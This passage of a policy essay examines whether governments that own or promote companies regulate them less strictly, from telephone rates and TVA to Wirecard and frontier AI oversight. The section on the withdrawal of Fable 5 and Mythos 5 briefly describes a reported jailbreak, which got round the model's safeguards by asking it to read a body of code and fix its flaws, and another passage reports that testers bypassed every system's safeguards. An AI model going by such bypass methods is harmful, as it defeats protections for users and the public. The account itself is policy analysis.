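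The study also provides little evidence about the effect of dividends, because local governments owned 302 of the 346 public power plants and 3,605 of the 3,797 public water utilities, while the regulators worked for a state or the federal government. In most cases the regulator's own employer had no money in the facility. So public ownership seems to make regulation less effective even without a financial conflict, because public managers find it harder to raise money and have less to fear from penalties. The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal made a similar prediction in 1977, warning that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible." Konisky was less pessimistic. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations, study finds* (2015), he said that privatisation was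 one possible solution, but that governments could also give public agencies more help to comply.

### What rivals paid to connect a call

European telephone companies are a closer test of the financial conflict, because national governments owned shares in them and also set up their regulators. Most EU countries opened their telephone markets to competition in 1998. A new company had to pay the old monopoly for every minute its customers spent calling people on the monopoly's network. A high rate protected the monopoly's profits, and therefore the value of the government's shares. The two companies could negotiate the rate, but the regulator could change it.

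Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, collected these rates for the 15 countries then in the EU from 1997 to 2003. On average, the state owned 41% of the old monopoly. They scored each regulator's legal independence from 0 to 12, giving a point for each safeguard, such as funding from industry fees, fixed terms for its heads, or a role for parliament in appointing them. The average score was about 6.5.

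In their preferred estimate, the extra amount that rivals paid per minute to a fully state-owned company, compared with a fully private one, was

2.62 − 0.344 × (independence score) eurocents.

At the average score, the premium is 0.38 cents, more than a third of the average rate of 1.07 cents. Each further safeguard removes 0.34 cents, so the premium reaches zero at a score of about 7.6. A simpler statistical method gives a premium of 0.46 cents, which reaches zero at a score of about 8.8. Where the state owned no shares, a more independent regulator made no clear difference to the rate.

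This is encouraging for anyone who wants to combine public stakes with independent regulators, but the exact numbers aren't very reliable. The study has only 101 observations, and many of the rates and scores barely changed from one year to the next. The formula also gives implausible results at the extremes. For Italy, which scored 10.25 in 2003, it predicts that a fully state-owned company would have charged 0.9 cents less than a private one, which is almost the whole average rate.

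The score counts only legal provisions. Britain scored just 5.75, although most experts considered its telephone regulator the most independent in the EU. Edwards and Waverman suspect that countries with weak traditions of independence adopt more formal safeguards to make up for it. They tried to correct for this kind of problem, but the correction uses a ranking made from the same scores, so it probably doesn't remove much of the bias. An earlier study of the same 15 countries in a single year, Bauer (2003), also found higher rates where the state owned more of the company, but no sign that independence helped. With 15 observations, it could easily have missed an effect. The evidence that regulators favour state-owned companies is therefore stronger than the evidence that making regulators independent reduces the favouritism.

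A plan to sell the shares can worsen the conflict between owning a company and regulating it, because buyers will pay more for a company with high expected profits. Governments about to privatise their telephone companies had a particular reason to keep rivals' costs high, so a temporary stake may be no safer than a permanent one.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority's coal plants

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that owned Browns Ferry, also ran eleven coal-fired plants. In November 1999 the EPA ordered it to obtain permits for work it had already done at nine of them. The EPA considered the work extensive enough to subject the plants to the stricter pollution limits for new facilities, while TVA called it routine maintenance.

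The EPA can sue a private company that ignores an order like this, but it believed it could not sue TVA. *EPA v. TVA*, the Department of Justice's petition to the Supreme Court, argues that because the president can dismiss the heads of both agencies, a lawsuit between them would amount to the executive branch suing itself. Presidential orders direct agencies to take such disputes to the attorney general or the White House budget office, both of which also answer to the president. In May 2000 the Justice Department warned TVA that it had no authority to sue the EPA either.

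TVA went to court anyway, and several private power companies joined it because they had similar projects to defend. Meanwhile, the EPA's internal appeals board held a six-day hearing and upheld about half of the alleged violations. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), the Eleventh Circuit appeals court rejected the government's theory. It held that the two agencies had a genuine dispute that a court could decide, partly because Congress had made TVA unusually independent. It also saw no reason why the EPA could not ask a court to enforce the EPA's decision.

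The EPA had not wanted to win on that point, and its victory was soon worthless. In June 2003 the Eleventh Circuit (2003) dismissed the case after concluding that the Clean Air Act unconstitutionally allowed heavy penalties for disobeying an EPA order before anyone had proved a violation in court. The order to TVA therefore had no legal force. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

The dispute ended in 2011 with a settlement in which TVA agreed to spend an estimated $3–5 billion on pollution controls, close 18 coal-fired units and pay $10 million in penalties (EPA, *Tennessee Valley Authority Clean Air Act Settlement*, 2011). The EPA expected the pollution cuts to prevent 1,200 to 3,000 early deaths a year, so the delay of more than eleven years probably led to many early deaths.

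Public ownership was only part of the reason for the delay. Duke Energy, a private company that the government sued over similar work in 2000, did not settle until 2015. The EPA did not go easy on TVA, which it pursued for over a decade, but it had difficulty because both belonged to the federal government. Alabama, Kentucky, North Carolina and Tennessee, which did not have that problem, filed their own complaint, and the resulting *TVA Consent Decree* (2011) made TVA's promises enforceable in court. Giving some enforcement power to another level of government can therefore help when a national government owns the polluter.

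A state-owned company can also ask the legislature for an exemption. Konisky and Teodoro recall that TVA lost a series of rulings over its Tellico Dam, which threatened an endangered species, and then persuaded Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

### The Canadian reactor that made medical isotopes

Canada's nuclear regulator was strict with a state-owned company, and the government overruled it. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) ran an old research reactor at Chalk River, Ontario. The reactor produced more than half of the world's medical isotopes, the radioactive materials doctors use to diagnose and treat cancer and heart disease. It closed for routine maintenance on 18 November 2007 and stayed closed because AECL had not connected two cooling pumps to a backup power supply that could survive an earthquake. According to World Nuclear News' *Fallout from isotope crisis hits top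 regulator*, Linda Keen, president of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, insisted that AECL finish this work before restarting the reactor.

Hospitals began to run short of isotopes. Gary Lunn, the natural resources minister, was responsible for both AECL and the commission. He telephoned Keen on 5 and 8 December, urging her to find a quick solution. AECL proposed running the reactor with one of the pumps connected, but Keen replied that its safety case was incomplete. On 11 December the government directed the commission to take patients' health into account and introduced an emergency bill to restart the reactor. Parliament passed it unanimously, according to Electricity Forum's *Government fires head of nuclear safety commission*. On 15 January 2008 the cabinet removed Keen as president.

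Lunn defended the decision the next day at a hearing of Canada's House of Commons. He said two outside experts thought the reactor would be safer with one new pump than it had ever been, and a senior official at the commission had told Parliament the same. He thought Keen should have arranged a hearing quickly instead of waiting for AECL to finish its paperwork. Keen put the chance of fuel damage without the pumps' backup supply at one in a thousand, and said the international standard was one in a million. AECL (2008) replied that no such standard existed.

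The government may well have been right to want the reactor restarted. A regulator that ignores patients waiting for a scan makes the mistake that critics of single-purpose agencies warn about. But the emergency law had already restarted the reactor, after politicians voted in public and could be held to account for it. Dismissing Keen five weeks later did nothing more for the patients, and it gave her successors a reason to hesitate before keeping a state-owned reactor closed.

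Keen challenged her removal and lost. Chase (2009) reported in *Ottawa's ouster of nuclear watchdog lawful, court rules* that the judge held she had served as president "at pleasure", so the government did not have to prove misconduct. The Federal Court of Canada (2009) noted that she had remained an ordinary member of the commission until she resigned that September. The government could thus replace the commission's president, even though she kept her seat and vote.

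It is less clear that state ownership caused the clash, because a private reactor supplying half the world's isotopes would have put a minister under much the same pressure. Ownership probably did more harm earlier. Lunn himself told the hearing that governments had neglected AECL's funding for more than fifteen years, and such neglect can leave a publicly owned reactor without a safety upgrade it needs.

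### Japan keeps Tepco's largest plant closed

The best evidence that a regulator can be strict with a company the state owns comes from Japan. After the Fukushima meltdowns, Tepco could not compensate the victims without help. In 2012 a state-backed compensation fund put ¥1 trillion into the company and took just over half of the voting shares. The new Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened a few weeks later, had to decide whether Tepco could restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a seven-reactor plant with the largest capacity in the world.

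The Japanese government needed the money that restarting Tepco's reactors would bring. Tepco expected each restarted reactor to improve its finances by roughly ¥100 billion a year. The government hoped to make about ¥4 trillion by eventually selling its Tepco shares, and to use that money to clean up the land around Fukushima.

In September 2020 a Tepco employee used a colleague's identity card to enter the plant's main control room. Inspectors later learned that intruder detection equipment had been broken in many places, without adequate substitutes. In April 2021 the regulator prohibited Tepco from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, so it could not load fuel and start a reactor.

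The prohibition stayed in place after the government began to push for restarts. In August 2022, when the war in Ukraine had made imported fuel very expensive, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida said he wanted seven more reactors running from the following summer, including two at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. But in May 2023 the regulator found that Tepco's improvements still fell short on four of 27 points, and it did not lift the prohibition until 27 December.

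Legal protection made this much easier than it would have been in Canada. Japan's prime minister appoints the regulator's five commissioners to five-year terms with parliament's consent, and can dismiss them only on narrow grounds. No minister can direct their decisions. The law also restricts the regulator's staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power. The regulator could stop the plant on its own authority, whereas Japan's old Nuclear Safety Commission could do little more than advise. The industry ministry helped to supervise the fund that held the shares, so arm's-length ownership doesn't explain the result.

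Circumstances also helped. Few politicians wanted to be seen rescuing Tepco, of all companies, from a nuclear safety regulator. The faults were also easy to understand, since a broken intruder alarm is harder to dispute than a calculation of earthquake risk. And the prohibition may have hurt the state less than it seems, because Tepco also needed the agreement of the local governor, who did not give it until November 2025. The first reactor restarted only in January 2026. The regulator would have faced more pressure if it had been the only obstacle to a restart.

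The regulator also made mistakes. Its staff heard about the borrowed identity card within a day or so but did not tell the commissioners for months, and in the meantime the commissioners approved Tepco's new safety rules for running the plant. Even so, the regulator blocked a majority state-owned company from opening the plant for more than two and a half years, while a prime minister publicly wanted it open. Regulators can be strict with a company in which the state has a stake, at least when the regulator's heads cannot easily lose their jobs.

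### Wirecard and favour without shares

A minister who has publicly praised a private company, or taken its chief executive on a trade mission, will be embarrassed if it fails. The company may also employ many voters or be the country's only serious competitor in a new industry. Officials can then start to treat its critics as opponents of the country. The regulator's staff don't need instructions to know that the government favours the company, because they follow the news. Such favour may have affected how American regulators treated Boeing, though Boeing's lobbying and its control of technical information make the effect hard to isolate.

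Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, is a clearer example. It was one of Germany's few large technology companies, and in September 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of the country's thirty leading shares. Early in 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that staff in Wirecard's Singapore office were suspected of forging contracts, and the share price fell sharply.

BaFin, the German financial regulator, responded by protecting the shares. In February 2019 it banned new short selling of Wirecard for two months, the first time it had imposed such a ban for a single company. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, so they profit when bad news comes out. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against several traders and two *Financial Times* journalists, whom it suspected of manipulating the market. It did ask the private body that then checked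 German companies' accounts to examine Wirecard's, but that body had few staff and made little progress. On a visit to China in September, Chancellor Angela Merkel spoke up for Wirecard's plans to expand there. In June 2020, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its money probably did not exist, and collapsed.

Wirecard's status probably made BaFin too ready to believe it, but other mistakes contributed. Munich prosecutors had passed on a claim that journalists were trying to blackmail the company, and the claim turned out to be baseless. BaFin had classed Wirecard as a technology company, so it directly supervised only the group's bank. The auditors had approved the accounts for years. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, had also supported the ban on short selling.

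In a November 2020 review of BaFin's work, the same authority found that BaFin's frequent and detailed reports to the finance ministry increased the risk of political influence. It did not establish that ministers had told BaFin what to do. In 2021 Germany replaced BaFin's president and gave the agency stronger powers to investigate companies' accounts, but left it under the finance ministry's supervision. The reform therefore did more to strengthen BaFin's powers than to distance it from politicians who wanted Wirecard to succeed.

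### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the EU's AI Act

A government that wants to help a national champion can also try to change the law before any regulator applies it. France, Germany and Italy did this in late 2023 by lobbying other lawmakers as the EU was finishing its AI Act. The EU did not yet have a regulator for general-purpose AI models, so they could not have asked one for leniency.

The European Parliament wanted binding duties for companies that develop AI models able to write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Two young European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, objected. Mistral, founded in Paris that April, had Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, as an adviser and early shareholder. Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, had just announced more than $500 million in funding, mostly from German companies, and Germany's economics minister, Robert Habeck, had taken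 part in the announcement. Both companies argued that the EU should regulate particular uses of AI, such as in hiring or medicine, and not the underlying models. Otherwise, they said, European companies would struggle to catch up with American ones.

In November the three governments circulated a paper that largely adopted this position. It proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would publish information about their models and follow a code of conduct, with no penalties at first for breaking it. The French state had a small financial interest in Mistral through its public investment bank, but ministers surely cared far more about having a European rival to OpenAI than about any return on that investment.

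It is hard to say how much the two companies changed the governments' minds. Some ministers already thought the EU regulated technology too heavily, and American companies were also lobbying against strict rules. But the governments' position was very close to the companies' own, and O's move from minister to adviser gave Mistral unusually good access.

The governments did not get their way. Negotiators agreed in December 2023 on a law with binding duties, which came into force in August 2024. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document how it works, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took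 more than 10²⁵ calculations. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The resistance probably won some concessions. Developers who release their models openly, as Mistral often did, are exempt from some documentation requirements unless the model poses a systemic risk. The threshold of 10²⁵ was also probably too high to cover any model Mistral had trained by then. A few days after the deal, President Emmanuel Macron still complained that Europe was regulating technologies it might never produce.

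The case for protecting these two companies has since weakened. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament complained that Mistral had campaigned as Europe's alternative to the American companies while negotiating with one of them. Later that year Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest models and turned to helping businesses and governments use AI. Mistral has grown much larger, which supports its backers' judgement of its prospects but not necessarily their warnings about the law.

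In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive and dozens of other European business leaders asked for a two-year pause in applying important parts of the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models, and the duties for new models took effect in August. Mistral and Aleph Alpha both signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply. In November 2025, France and Germany supported postponing a different part of the Act, on high-risk uses of AI. That postponement became law in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

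Lobbying and leniency need different remedies. An independent regulator might have questioned Wirecard's accounts sooner, but it could not have enforced a duty on AI developers if France, Germany and Italy had kept that duty out of the law. The three governments could not do so alone because they needed the agreement of the European Parliament and of other countries with no AI champion to protect. Leniency is also harder to notice than lobbying. Journalists obtained the three governments' paper within days, while BaFin's misplaced trust in Wirecard became obvious only when the money was missing. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there is still little evidence about whether it will be easier on Mistral than on Mistral's American competitors.

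## Where do governments now both back and police frontier AI?

By late 2026 the European Commission and the governments of the United States, Britain, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates were all trying to build up frontier AI while guarding against its dangers. Their arrangements differ most in who owns shares and in whether anyone has a clear legal power to stop the release of a model.

| Government | Who funds the industry | Who owns shares | Who tests models | Who can stop a release |
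|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal departments, through grants, loans and contracts | Mostly the Commerce Department, in chipmakers and other suppliers | A centre in the Commerce Department; the National Security Agency | Commerce has done so with export controls, on disputed legal grounds |
| Britain | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The same department's sovereign AI fund | AI Security Institute, in the same department | Nobody, under any law written for AI models |
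| European Union | The Commission and national governments | Mainly national public banks | AI Office, part of the Commission | The Commission, under the AI Act |
| South Korea | Ministry of Science and ICT | State-backed investment funds | AI Safety Institute, at a state research institute | The ministry, if a developer breaks the AI Basic Act |
| United Arab Emirates | State funds and companies | State funds, including stakes in American developers | No body with a published duty to do so | The rulers in practice, without a specific law |

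The US government supports developers of frontier models mainly by buying from them and promoting them. In July 2025, for example, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The government has not bought shares in any developer of frontier models, although some people want it to. It holds shares in companies further back in the supply chain, especially chipmakers.

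### One department with four jobs

The Department of Commerce holds most of these stakes. It promotes American exports, and since October 2025 it has run a programme to help companies sell whole packages of American chips, models and software abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security decides who abroad may buy advanced chips. The department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal centre that tests AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is in charge of all four activities.

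Even the testing centre has a role in promoting the technology. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models by agreement with the companies and cannot forbid a release. When Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That September it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. The finding may well be right, but the opposite finding would have been awkward for a centre with a duty to defend American technology.

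CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also handles some of the share deals. In July 2026 NIST announced letters of intent to give seven companies a combined $874 million for semiconductor research, according to *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026). In return, the Commerce Department would get a minority stake in each company. The largest award, up to $300 million, was for the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. The NIST staff who negotiate these deals are separate from those who test models.

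The practical case for putting so much in one department is that officials who decide which chips foreign buyers can get need to know what AI models can do with those chips, and CAISI's engineers are well placed to tell them. But when the staff who promote exports disagree with the staff who license them, the dispute goes to a secretary who is responsible for both.

### The Intel shares

The largest of Commerce's early deals gave the government 9.9% of Intel, the American chipmaker. Under terms Intel announced in August 2025, the government would get 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion in total. It would pay with money it had awarded to Intel but not yet handed over: $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, and $3.2 billion for a programme to make secure chips for the military.

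A few days earlier, Lutnick had said the shares would carry no votes, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). In the final deal they do carry votes, but the government must vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. It has no seat on the board and no special right to information. These terms make it hard for officials to run Intel, but they also protect the company's managers. If every shareholder votes and the government backs the board, the board's opponents need about 55.5% of the remaining votes to win, instead of 50%. TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* reports that Intel warned in a securities filing that the holding "reduces the voting and other governance rights of stockholders".

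The stake is mostly passive, but one term discourages Intel from selling its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. For five years, the government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's ownership of the foundry falls below 51%. The new shares would dilute everyone else's, so shareholders have a reason to oppose a sale. The department that negotiated the stake also awards Intel's grants and controls its exports, so the government is not an arm's-length owner.

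Court documents from a shareholder's lawsuit show how Commerce obtained the shares. According to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), Commerce lawyer David Shapiro told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". A summary for the directors recorded his warning that refusing would have consequences he could not predict. He also urged the company to consider how the administration's support could help it, for example in winning business. The board's minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later.

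The shareholder, Richard Paisner, calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December. If Paisner's account is right, the danger here was a department using its power over a company to become its shareholder, rather than leniency.

By 30 July 2026 the government had announced 37 deals involving direct ownership, worth $27.6 billion, and Commerce had made 24 of them (Hillman, 2026, *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*). By late October it was a shareholder in about 40 companies, though no agency publishes an official list (Ehsan, 2026, *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*). Senator Todd Young, a Republican who helped draft the CHIPS Act, has said that Congress never meant the act to make the government a major shareholder.

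### A tariff on chips passing through

The US government also takes a share of some sales. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences, but it issued them only in August, after Nvidia and its rival AMD had agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from these sales. This raised legal questions, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the main export-control statute forbids charging a fee to consider a licence application.

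In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, and that the government would take 25%. This time his administration turned the payment into an import tariff. He set the tariff in Proclamation 11002, issued on 14 January 2026 under a law that lets presidents adjust import duties (Thompson Hine, *President Trump Announces New 25% Section 232 Tariff*). It applies to a narrow set of chips "not intended for use in the United States" (White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*).

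The government can use an import tariff to earn money from exports to China because the chips pass through the United States on the way. Factories in Taiwan make them, and Commerce's licensing rules require a test in the United States before they go on to China. The government collects the duty when they arrive for testing. MLex's *US imposes 25 percent tariffs on certain semiconductor chips* (2026) noted that Trump could widen or drop the tariff after an update due by 1 July. In November, Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) still gave the rate as 25%.

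The tariff creates a sharper conflict than owning shares does, because the government collects it only if Commerce grants the licence. Suppose a licence allows Nvidia to sell $1 billion of chips, half of it profit. The tariff would bring in roughly $250 million. If the government instead owned 10% of Nvidia, its share of the profit would be $50 million. The tariff can be defended as a restraint, since it makes each sale less profitable and should reduce sales. But it doesn't limit what a Chinese developer can do with the chips it buys.

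The tariff can't have raised much so far. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In late August Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026). The Chinese government wanted companies to buy Chinese chips and refused most deliveries. On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 there.

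### Thirty days' early access

The Trump administration came to office opposed to licensing AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and on 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) commits the government to avoiding "overly burdensome regulation" and also sets up a way for officials to examine powerful models early.

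Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps to select. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The order concerns hacking, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only because it helped people make biological weapons.

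The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work, and Commerce has only a consulting role, through NIST. So the department with most of the shares does not decide which models to examine. But an earlier draft, from May, had left the commerce secretary out of the consultations, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). That draft had also allowed up to 90 days of access, and some people in the industry wanted 14.

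### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce showed that it could stop a release without a licensing law. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. On the afternoon of 12 June, it received a letter forbidding access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone.

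Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's side. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but Anthropic believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, that worked by asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws in a demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It obeyed the order but said the same standard would halt almost every new model. It also said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

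The legal basis was weak. Export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But the Bureau of Industry and Security had previously said that potential access alone does not count, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The Bureau could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for them.

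Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and access returned from 1 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique from a left-leaning think tank, says that OpenAI got permission for a broad launch on 8 July. It argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional when it had just watched Anthropic lose two products. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a right-leaning think tank, reaches the same conclusion.

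The withdrawal is strong evidence that officials who promote a technology can also police it severely. The secretary whose department promotes American AI abroad cut off all customers' access to a leading American model for nearly three weeks. The withdrawal is weaker evidence of impartial policing, because Anthropic was already out of favour. The company had been fighting the Defense Department since February over the terms of military use of its models, and the administration was trying in court to label it a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have taken the same action against Mythos for good reasons. But without published standards, outsiders cannot tell whether a company the president liked would have received the same letter.

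### Britain's science department

In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology does most of the work of both promoting and overseeing frontier AI. It represents the AI industry within government, seeks foreign investment, and runs a sovereign AI fund of up to £500 million to back British AI companies. It also includes the AI Security Institute, whose researchers test models from the leading developers, often before release. The institute depends on the companies' cooperation and cannot block a model.

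In July 2025 the department combined these jobs in a single agreement with OpenAI, which covered possible investment in British data centres and the sharing of technical information with the institute. If the institute's findings angered OpenAI, the same ministers could lose both the investment and the information. A smaller risk would arise if the fund held shares in a company that the institute had to test.

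So far the institute has not obviously held back. In December 2025 it reported that its researchers had found ways round the safeguards of every system they had tested. It also helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. But criticising the whole industry is easier than naming one valued investor, so these reports do not show how the institute would handle a damaging discovery about a single company.

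The department's role as promoter may have had more influence on what it did not do. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models, but the government had introduced no bill to create them by the end of 2025. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly because they feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. They also wanted to stay close to the Trump administration, a reason for delay that would have applied even if the department had no industry to promote.

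### Brussels, Seoul and Abu Dhabi

The European Commission has the clearest power to stop a release. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw one. The same office also promotes European AI. The Commission plans about €30 billion of "gigafactories", large computing centres for training models, though most of the money was still missing in August, according to Stan. National governments hold most of the shares that public bodies own in European developers. France's public investment bank, for example, has a stake in Mistral. The Commission therefore has less money at risk than France does when it judges Mistral, but it still has an interest in the company's success because Mistral is one of the few companies able to fill the gigafactories.

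South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has something close to a combined mandate to promote and regulate AI. It administers the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, which covers both the development of AI and public trust in it. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. It also runs a competition to build Korean frontier models, for which it supplies scarce chips. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, from the competition, partly because Naver's model used a component from a Chinese one. The ministry is evidently willing to rule against a leading Korean company, but in this case it was protecting the country's technological independence rather than safety.

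In the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, holds most of the important positions in AI. He chairs the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy, the country's leading AI company, G42, and MGX, an investment company that has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. No independent regulator checks frontier models. The most demanding conditions on G42 have come from abroad, because it needs American chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved large chip sales to G42 on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. The department was also promoting American technology at the time, so G42's main outside supervisor wanted the sales to go ahead.

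### Has a stake softened any decision?

The clearest American example is the Intel agreement. Intel had already received $2.2 billion in CHIPS grants, and Commerce had the right to reclaim money if Intel broke its promises or to share in its profits if the projects did unusually well. Commerce gave up both rights when it took the shares. Intel said this would make the capital permanent. The exchange may have been a fair deal for taxpayers, but it weakened the department's control over how Intel used public money. It did not directly affect AI safety.

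The licences for Nvidia's H200 are the most worrying case. Kessler, who runs the regulator, had pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some approvals went ahead over other agencies' objections. Each approval could bring the treasury a quarter of the chips' value.

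But the money is only one possible motive, and probably not the main one, since so few chips were reaching China. Trump had already decided to allow the sales, and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang had long argued that leaving the Chinese market would hurt the American industry. A bureau chief who tells slow-moving staff to carry out the president's policy is not necessarily biased. Even after Congress released details of the approvals, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the exports needed no further restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The events of August 2025 point more strongly to money as a motive, because the companies received the H20 licences only after agreeing to pay.

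A separate dispute concerns an inquiry into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. After Nvidia's lawyer called Kessler, Commerce investigators learned that they had to clear any contact with Nvidia through him, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). Commerce has not said who gave that instruction. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for the records. A Justice Department official has said the department has no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). If the instruction resulted from the call, it would look more like industry influence than a pursuit of tariff revenue.

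Commerce has also acted against Nvidia's interests. On 16 November it announced a rule requiring more licences for sales to data centres abroad, where Chinese companies had been renting American chips (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue next year, according to Technopolis News. A department determined to protect Nvidia would not have issued it. Still, Nvidia's standing in Washington was unusually low because Huang had resigned under pressure a few days earlier. The rule also mostly affects chips shipped directly from Asian factories to other countries, on which the government collects no tariff.

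The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, owns no shares in AI companies and has no duty to promote them. Yet in December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake reviews, and cited the president's plan for speeding up AI. The order had been controversial from the start, so cancelling it may have been right, but the FTC gave the promotion of AI as a reason for relaxing enforcement, with no public stake involved.

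Less than a year later, the FTC was investigating much larger companies. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It has since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. This is evidence that a government committed to AI "dominance" can still police its leading companies. It is weaker evidence about the value of an independent regulator, because Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 and has ordered independent agencies to accept White House supervision.

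The government owned no shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, so the subpoenas and the withdrawal order can't show how officials would treat a company it partly owned. The conflict of roles at Commerce is documented, but proving bias would require a comparison like the one Edwards and Waverman made for telephone companies. Researchers could, for example, check whether GlobalFoundries gets export licences faster than similar chipmakers in which the government owns no shares. They would need to know which companies the government owns shares in, when it bought them and how it decided each application. The government publishes no official list of its stakes, and in November it was still refusing to release the framework it uses to examine new AI models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

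## Would a public stake in AI companies weaken oversight or strengthen it?

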